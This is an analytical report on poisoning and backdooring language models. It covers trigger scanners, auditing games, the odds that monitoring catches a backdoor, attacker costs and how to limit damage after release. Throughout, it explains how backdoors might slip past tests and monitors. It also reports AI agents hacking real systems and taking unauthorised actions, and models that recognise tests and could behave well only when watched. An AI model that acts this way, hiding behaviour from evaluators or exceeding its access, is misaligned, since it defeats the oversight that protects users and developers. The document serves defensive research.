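The payload might appear in a test without anybody recognising it as suspicious. If a grader recognises it with probability g, the chance of discovery is 1 − (1 − f·r·g)^N. For a trigger that occurs in one prompt in 10,000 and always works, the chance of discovery over 10,000 prompts is 63% if the grader notices every payload, 39% if they notice half, and 9.5% if they notice a tenth.

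A trigger that made the model output gibberish would be hard to overlook. It would be easier to miss a security weakness in a long program, which would look like an ordinary mistake, or praise for a brand, which would look like an opinion. Even a strange reply might seem like a random glitch unless someone reran the prompt and worked out which words had caused it.

A recent case suggests that graders can miss dramatic events. A faulty set-up connected Claude to the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. In three incidents it hacked real websites, and thezvi notes that Anthropic found out only from a large review of old records, prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic later reported four incidents and a further scan, in which Claude read 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler first stage had flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others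 as serious. A developer that knows what to look for can check an enormous number of test records, but before release nobody would know what a backdoor's payload looked like.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude faces a similar problem. According to thezvi, a second round of automated filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true ones. People then read around 50 records a week. They should eventually see repeated misbehaviour if the filter discards true alarms at random, but they could miss one kind indefinitely if the filter always discards it.

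### Scanning a model for memorised poison

Testers can search for a trigger deliberately instead of waiting for it to turn up. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the payload.

It first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so that the model writes the message itself. It does this 510 times with different settings for choosing each word. Poisoned models often reproduce examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out strings that keep recurring in the output, places each one in front of ordinary questions and calculates

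score = a × attention + b × randomness + c × normality.

Attention measures how much the model draws on the string while processing the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for a trigger, because a poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately. Randomness measures how unpredictable the reply is, and it falls sharply when the payload is a fixed sentence. Normality measures how likely the model is to still give its usual reply. The constants a, b and c set the weight of each part. A low score makes a string suspicious, so the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring strings and flags the model if any of them changes the model's replies enough.

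The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights.

| Planted behaviour | Models tested | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Writing insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| None | 13 | 0 |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all thirteen. When the scanner missed a backdoor, either the trigger had not stood out among the recurring strings or its score had not been among the ten lowest. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code but looked nothing like the real trigger. Finding such a string would be good enough for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

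Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed payloads and may miss other types of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger.

The scanner's first step, drawing out the poisoned examples, is the most doubtful for poison from the web. All 47 poisoned models had learned their backdoors in supervised fine-tuning, from examples in the same chat format that the scanner uses to prompt the model. A planted web page would not have that format, and the model would have gone through all its post-training since training on it. A developer could prompt the model with fragments of web text instead, but nobody seems to have tested whether this would recover a few hundred poisoned documents from a pretraining run.

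### Trying candidate triggers one by one

Hughes and colleagues compared ways of finding a trigger when the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. They fine-tuned backdoors into about 800 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

The simplest method worked best. The researchers inserted about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. Across 28 combinations of model and attack, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. Methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one and produced general jailbreaks instead.

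The search was easier than a real one because the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate in the position used in training. Checking every one-token trigger is practical, but 24,000 tokens can form about 8 × 10²¹ sequences of five, which is too many to check. Random tokens also caused many false alarms. In one model trained to obey harmful requests, the typical random token got it to obey 53% of them, and in another model the real trigger ranked 345th. Real triggers weakened the connection between the prompt and the weights involved in the behaviour more than false ones did, so the researchers could remove most false alarms by measuring this effect for each candidate.

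Comparing related models makes the search easier. In 2024, Rando and Tramèr helped run a competition to find triggers in five versions of the open model Llama 2, each with a different backdoor that made it obey harmful requests. Several of the best teams looked for tokens whose internal representations differed most between the versions. But Hughes and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume that a defender will have a clean model to compare against. A frontier developer has earlier models, but if it trained them from different random starting weights, their internal representations would not line up with the new model's.

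### Probes and auditing games

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that probes could accurately detect when the models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found internal features that responded reliably to the triggers in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that such methods need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a tester would not have. Probes may be more useful after release, when they could monitor real prompts and flag a triggered backdoor even if the payload looked innocent. In the formula, they increase g but not f.

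In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to discover it. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. An outsider who could only publish text would struggle to hide an objective equally well, since Anthropic needed heavy-handed training to plant this one and then intensive training to stop the model from revealing it.

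*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent investigated 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, covering 14 hidden behaviours, one of them a subtle loyalty to Russia's interests. It could make ten guesses after each investigation. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations using conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the most useful extra tool, which wrote many different openings for the model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less.

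Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were much easier to audit than those trained on example conversations. With the best tool, the agent identified the behaviour in more than 80% of investigations of the document-trained models. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%. Planted web pages resemble the documents more than the conversations, which is somewhat encouraging for defenders. However, Sheshadri and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each behaviour, and many of the behaviours showed up in ordinary conversation.

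The behaviour most like a triggered backdoor was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered it by asking questions. When a tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another. Microsoft's scanner also relies on models' tendency to produce text that resembles their training data.

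The agent sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, it read summaries that described a model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, which was the planted behaviour, but it reported flattery instead. A stronger auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make fewer of these mistakes.

### Backdoors planted in pretraining

All of these searches used models whose backdoors or hidden behaviours came from training after pretraining. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors planted during pretraining, in models with 1 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion weights. Each trigger made the model switch language. However, the researchers already knew the triggers and were studying how the backdoors worked.

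Lasnier and colleagues identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the language of ordinary text. Depending on the model, between three and six heads were in both groups, so the backdoor relied partly on components the model already used. A scanner that looks for a separate mechanism might therefore miss the backdoor, although the researchers hope that defenders can exploit the overlap.

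Testing could also miss a trigger that was planted early. *BackFlush* (2026) discusses an earlier detector, POTS, which fine-tunes saved snapshots of a model on clean data and looks for unusual changes in the weights. POTS treats the poison's effects as normal if the poison was present from early in training, as it would be if poisoned pages were scattered through a pretraining corpus.

The missing experiment is a blind search for planted triggers, and it would be fairly cheap. Researchers could use Souly and colleagues' models, which have backdoors from a known number of pretraining documents, or train similar ones. After giving the models clean post-training, they could ask a team that did not know the triggers to find them. The team would also test models without backdoors, to measure false alarms.

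### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest company hired to train a model can plant a backdoor that the customer has no feasible way to find, so a better scanner would not find planted triggers in every setting.

The first proof concerns customers who can only test the model's answers. The company adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it finds one. The signature can be hidden in tiny details of the input, and only someone with the secret key can produce it. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester has more than a negligible chance of finding an input on which the clean and backdoored models give different answers. However, a customer who examined the weights might see the extra component.

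The second proof applies even to customers who have the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple models. One type calculates many random features of each input and trains only the final layer, which combines them. The dishonest company uses clean data and follows the training procedure exactly, but secretly replaces the random features with ones that contain a pattern. Telling these from truly random features would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer.

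Both methods require control of the training, because the company must either add a component or choose the random numbers. Someone who plants documents can't do either, so the model would have to learn the signature check from examples, and nobody has shown that a model could learn it from a few hundred web pages. An outsider who got malicious code into the training software could do more, since the code could alter the weights or the random numbers.

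The first proof means that testing a language model's answers can never, on its own, rule out a backdoor planted by someone who controlled the weights. The second proof does not apply to language models, because their training changes every layer. It is an open question whether a backdoor learned from documents could also be undetectable to someone with the weights. The backdoors of this kind that researchers have examined are much cruder than Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions. Many respond to fragments of the trigger, and poisoned models often reproduce the text that taught them the backdoor.

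### After release

Users supply far more prompts than any tester. Suppose a product receives 100 million prompts a day, the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, and it produces the payload one time in ten. The payload would then appear about ten times a day, or 900 times in 90 days. If each appearance had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to an investigation, the chance of discovery in that period would be 59%. The chance of seeing the payload at least once in 10,000 tests before release would be 0.1%.

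A trigger that occurred in one prompt in 10,000 and always worked would produce 10,000 payloads a day, and someone would almost certainly discover it within the first day or so. An attacker who uses a common phrase as the trigger therefore needs a payload that people do not recognise as a payload. Subtle flaws can go unreported for much longer, as the insecure code from DeepSeek's R1 did.

Ordinary users would not expose a trigger that was a random string, because only the attacker would use it. But each use of the developer's own service would leave a record. If the payload were a command that fetched a program from an unknown address, monitoring might catch the command even if nobody had guessed the trigger.

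### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Anthropic learned this by examining the model's internals. It called this kind of awareness the biggest challenge in its assessment of Opus 4.6. To limit it, Anthropic ran most of its important tests both normally and while suppressing the internal activity linked to suspicion. It also used realistic tools and instructions, and rejected test messages that looked fake.

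A model's ability to recognise tests makes little difference to a backdoor with a fixed trigger, which stays inactive in tests because the trigger is missing. It matters more for a hidden loyalty that depends on judgement, since the model could behave well whenever an input looked like a test. In the case with a 63% chance of seeing the payload, that chance would fall to 51% if the model recognised 29% of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, and to about 5% if it recognised 95% of them. No published experiment has shown that an outsider could plant a loyalty that the model would hide in this way.

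A simple trigger, such as the year in *Sleeper Agents*, can also separate tests from real use without the model having to judge which is which. If an attacker chose a year after the model's release, most tests would lack the trigger, but once that year came, any prompt that gave the current date would contain it. Testers can guard against this by running the same tests with many different dates.

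## What an outside tamperer could realistically achieve

Present evidence suggests that the goals an outsider could reach most easily are the least valuable to an attacker. A few hundred planted documents might make a model write gibberish about an obscure subject, but nobody has shown that planted web text can give a model a hidden loyalty. A more worrying possibility, which falls between these two, is that an outsider could make an agent run a harmful command when it reads text already on a victim's computers.

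### Published threat assessments

Banerjee and Aarne describe basic backdoors as already technically feasible, and consider poisoning pretraining data a relatively easy way to plant them because the attacker needs no inside access. They worry less about political bias, since evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking a model about politics. They think current models lack the independence to scheme on anyone's behalf, though models may soon acquire it.

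As part of their case, they imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. To get 250 documents past the filter, an attacker would have to supply 250,000, which at 287 million tokens would be only 0.00029% of the training data. That percentage is a little misleading, because the attacker still needs 250,000 documents, all of which must first survive crawling and routine curation. Also, the figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiment, which Anthropic describes as a test of simple backdoors with low-stakes effects.

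Forethought is more concerned with future models. Its January 2026 note, which it calls rough, ranks three attacks from most to least worrying: a loyalty that is always active, a loyalty that a password switches on, and a password that removes a model's safety rules, though the last may be much harder to defend against. Forethought thinks these attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. Both password scenarios rely on an insider to exploit the password after release, so an outsider would need an accomplice.

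Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says the company has seen no successful attempt to plant a backdoor for use against a government and thinks such an attempt is unlikely to succeed. But Anthropic knows too little about how governments use Claude to be confident that its tests would catch such a backdoor. Automatic filters cover much but not all of its training data, and staff check samples by hand. The company expects these checks to catch most openly harmful fine-tuning data and large quantities of suspicious data at any stage, but a few hundred innocuous-looking documents would fit neither description.

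Anthropic later acknowledged that the February report had overlooked its human feedback platforms as a source of risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The missing filters affected only what contractors could get out of the models. But human feedback is also training data, and Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were other unknown problems of this sort.

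Forethought thinks black-box audits could probably catch a hidden loyalty today, while Banerjee and Aarne think they would probably miss both hidden loyalties and simple backdoors. Lamerton and Roger's experiment supports Banerjee and Aarne, at least for narrow loyalties in small models, because direct questioning never exposed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew the principal. Forethought could still be right about loyalties that are always active, since testers would have many more chances to notice them.

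They also disagree about the easiest way to tamper with a model. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data the main route. Forethought thinks swapping a released model for a tampered one would probably be easier, and suspects that companies cannot yet reliably prevent this. An outsider could not make the swap, but a government able to break into the company could, and would then have less reason to spend months planting web pages.

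### Five goals compared

The table is based on the experiments and cases in earlier sections. The amounts refer to items that end up in the training data, so an outsider working through web comments might have to post about 25 times as many.

| Goal | Likely entry route | Tampering needed | How the trigger reaches the model | Gain | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a model fail on a topic | Web pages | About 250 documents | Users mention the topic | Nuisance, or silence on one subject | Strong that models learn it, but rewriting usually removes gibberish |
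| Shifting opinions or recommendations | Web articles and comments | Unknown, probably large | Users ask about the subject | Sales or political influence | Mixed: state media probably had an effect, but experiments with planted preferences conflict |
| Unlocking refused answers | Vendors or annotators | 200 reinforcement-learning tasks, or about 5% of ratings | The attacker types it | Small, because other jailbreaks exist | Moderate for post-training, but an attempt through pretraining failed |
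| Making an agent run a command or write insecure code | Web pages or code repositories | About 500,000 short documents for a command | It is already on the victim's computers, or the attacker supplies it | Access to victims' systems | Moderate, in small models |
| Planting a hidden loyalty | Probably a data vendor | Tens of thousands of examples in direct fine-tuning | The model recognises a suitable situation | Potentially the largest | Weak: no test with planted web text |

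For two of these goals, an attacker has simpler options. A marmalade maker could try to get flattering pages into the search results that chatbots read, which might change the chatbots' answers within days instead of months. It might not have to hide this. thezvi points out that much of the internet is already an attempt to influence people or AI models, and would not count ordinary promotion as deliberate misalignment.

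An attacker could use a backdoor to get answers that a model normally refuses to give, but anyone can already try to get them with jailbreaks for free. The backdoor may also have to get past classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers. Researchers at Anthropic have studied when black-box testing would miss a backdoor planted in such a classifier through poisoned fine-tuning data. An outsider using that method would have to poison the classifier's training data as well as the main model's.

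### A long wait with no feedback

Someone who poisons web pages has to do the work before learning anything about the training run. The developer's filters and data mixture are private and may change before the next model. Rehearsals are affordable, since a pretraining run like those of Hu and colleagues would cost around $5,000 on average at the $5 per chip-hour assumed earlier. But the attacker can't learn from a rehearsal whether a particular company's crawler will collect the pages, or whether that company's post-training will erase the backdoor.

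The attacker then has to wait for the model's release to try the trigger. The pages must be online before the developer collects its data, and Beam's pretraining and reinforcement learning alone took nearly eight weeks. If the trigger works in 1.8% of responses, as Hu and colleagues' rare string did in their largest model, the attacker needs about 165 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the payload once. All of those attempts could appear in the developer's logs. If nothing happens, the attacker won't know whether the crawler missed the pages, a filter dropped them or post-training removed the backdoor, and will have to wait for another model to try a correction.

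Suppose an attacker can make one attempt every six months, each with the 12% chance of success from the illustration in the first section. The first success would take over four years on average. Aiming the same pages at four developers would cut this to about 15 months if the outcomes were independent, but attacks on developers that share data sources would probably tend to succeed or fail together.

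A successful attacker may not have long to benefit, because customers soon move on to newer models. Planted pages could enter later training runs, but would face newer defences. Anthropic similarly argues that a model that tried to poison its successors would have to get the poison past future audits, which the company expects to be stronger than today's. Public web archives would keep the pages, so someone who discovered the trigger years later could still look for its source.

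### Backdoors and prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page, hoping the model will obey them. Anyone who can show an agent a backdoor's trigger can usually show it an instruction too, and can do so today without tampering with its training. A backdoor is therefore worth planting only if it can do something an injection can't.

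If the attacker has to deliver the trigger, a backdoor's advantage over an injected instruction is doubtful. An injected instruction that worked more than 1.8% of the time would beat Hu and colleagues' rare string. A trigger might still get past a filter that looks for instructions, because it need not contain one. An odd phrase in a file is also easier to explain away than an order to run a program.

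Banerjee and Aarne suggest that Chinese intelligence could use agents inside Western companies and government bodies to slip a passphrase into files that a poisoned coding model would read. But someone who can edit a company's code could often insert a security flaw directly. The passphrase would be useful mainly if it made the model add flaws to far more code than that person could change unnoticed.

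Natural triggers are a much better answer to the objection, because nobody has to deliver them. Hu and colleagues' natural trigger worked about half the time in a single response from the largest model. In the main version of Banerjee and Aarne's invented attack, the trigger is also an ordinary feature of American code, such as the way programmers write comments. Such a backdoor could affect computers where the attacker cannot place any text.

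The disadvantage of a natural trigger is that the attacker can't control who sets it off. Suppose the trigger exists at 10,000 companies, and each company that runs the payload has a one in 1,000 chance of tracing the problem to the model. The chance that at least one of them traces it is over 99.99%. If the trigger exists at only one company, the chance is 0.1%. A natural trigger is therefore most useful for spying on a particular target, but the attacker would have to know a lot about that target in advance.

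### Hobbyists, criminals and states

Hobbyists can publish web pages, code and comments as easily as anyone else. Delay and uncertainty may not deter them, because many want to make a point or show off rather than profit. They could probably do no more than make a model fail on one subject, though one who became an annotator might help get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Those who want recognition will tend to reveal what they have done.

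Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorist groups to be limited to similarly simple methods, such as crude poisoning of public datasets. They rate these groups as moderately likely to attempt an attack, but less likely than a state to succeed.

The paper leaves criminals off its list of main threats because ransomware and data theft pay better. It considers a scheme to bias the models investors use and profit from the resulting price changes, but the effect on trading would be unpredictable, the timing would be difficult and regulators might notice. This reasoning is less convincing for coding agents, because a tampered agent could run a command that steals the same passwords and access keys criminals already go after. Even so, a gang that can steal credentials now by compromising a software package has little reason to wait for the next model. The list also omits ordinary businesses, which have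 a clear motive to seek favourable recommendations from models and no need to break into anything.

States could attempt all five goals, though it is doubtful that they could instill a loyalty in the model. The Pravda network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, about seven times the 500,000 short documents that worked in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A year's output would supply that many if about one article in seven got into the training data. Close to that share of misleading prose survived FineWeb's filters in Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' tests, but far less survived DCLM-baseline's. A state could also place annotators with a vendor or tamper with server firmware.

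Banerjee and Aarne note two restraints on states. A government could face diplomatic consequences and retaliation if investigators traced an attack to it. Even a rich state has a limited supply of zero-days (software flaws that defenders don't yet know about), and may not want to use them on lower-priority targets. Planting web pages requires no zero-days and is relatively easy to deny, so it may appeal to states as a side project despite its low chance of success.

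### How AI agents change the cost

AI has made poisoned text cheap to write. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, 500,000 documents of 200 tokens each would cost $1,000. Getting them into the training data is harder, because the attacker needs websites that a crawler will visit, accounts that moderators will not delete, or access to a supplier. AI agents could help with all of these. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, warns that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

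Agents have already broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its cybersecurity safeguards.

Data vendors are likely to become more attractive targets as AI agents improve and make break-ins cheaper, especially small vendors with weak security. If agents cut the cost of compromising a vendor to $100,000, a criminal gang could afford it. The gang might then need only a few hundred poisoned tasks instead of hundreds of thousands of poisoned web documents.

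But AI agents can't make a developer release its model sooner. They also can't show an outsider how a company filters its data without breaking into the company, and then the attacker is no longer an outsider. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI to give less skilled groups abilities that once required a state, making attacks more numerous but individually less sophisticated. That would help developers in one way, since each clumsy attempt they caught would give them a reason to look for others.

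An AI agent might also attempt tampering for its own reasons. Banerjee and Aarne listed misaligned AI systems among the main threats, but thought the models of the time probably couldn't carry out such an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so agents can now do at least the hacking.

### Limiting the damage after release

A model with a planted behaviour can do only what its surroundings allow. Banerjee and Aarne recommend treating every model as possibly compromised, by monitoring what it does, restricting it to narrow tasks and running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain damage. For example, an agent without internet access can't carry out Hu and colleagues' planted command, which fetches a program from the attacker. But sandboxes can fail, as Anthropic found when a faulty test set-up let Claude enter real systems.

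Many agents can also ask a person to approve risky actions. Suppose a backdoored agent asks 50 users for permission to run a harmful command, and each has a 10% chance of recognising it as harmful. On average, 45 would approve it, but there is a 99.5% chance that at least one would recognise it, which would probably expose the attack. If the attacker had only one target, the chance of recognition would be just 10%.

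None of these limits helps much against a payload made of words. Biased advice does harm when someone reads and believes it, so a sandbox doesn't prevent it. According to thezvi, Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude skips steps where the model uses no tools, on the theory that they can't be dangerous. thezvi objects that this would miss attempts to persuade the user. Reading a model's written reasoning might expose a loyalty that involves planning, but a fixed backdoor requires no planning and might leave nothing suspicious there.

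Organisations can also limit how much they rely on a model. Anthropic argues that governments are generally slow to adopt new technology, which would limit a compromised model's influence on important decisions. Banerjee and Aarne are less reassured, and cite a survey in which 64% of American federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. Both could be right, because using a chatbot to draft emails gives it much less power than letting an AI agent change government software.

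Insecure code is the hardest payload to contain. A developer can withdraw a backdoored model within hours of discovering the problem, but customers would still be running the insecure programs it had written. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical attack, discovery takes nine months, and by then governments and companies can no longer tell safe code from insecure code and have to rewrite years of work. Customers could reduce the amount of rewriting by recording which model wrote each piece of code, so that they would know what to check.
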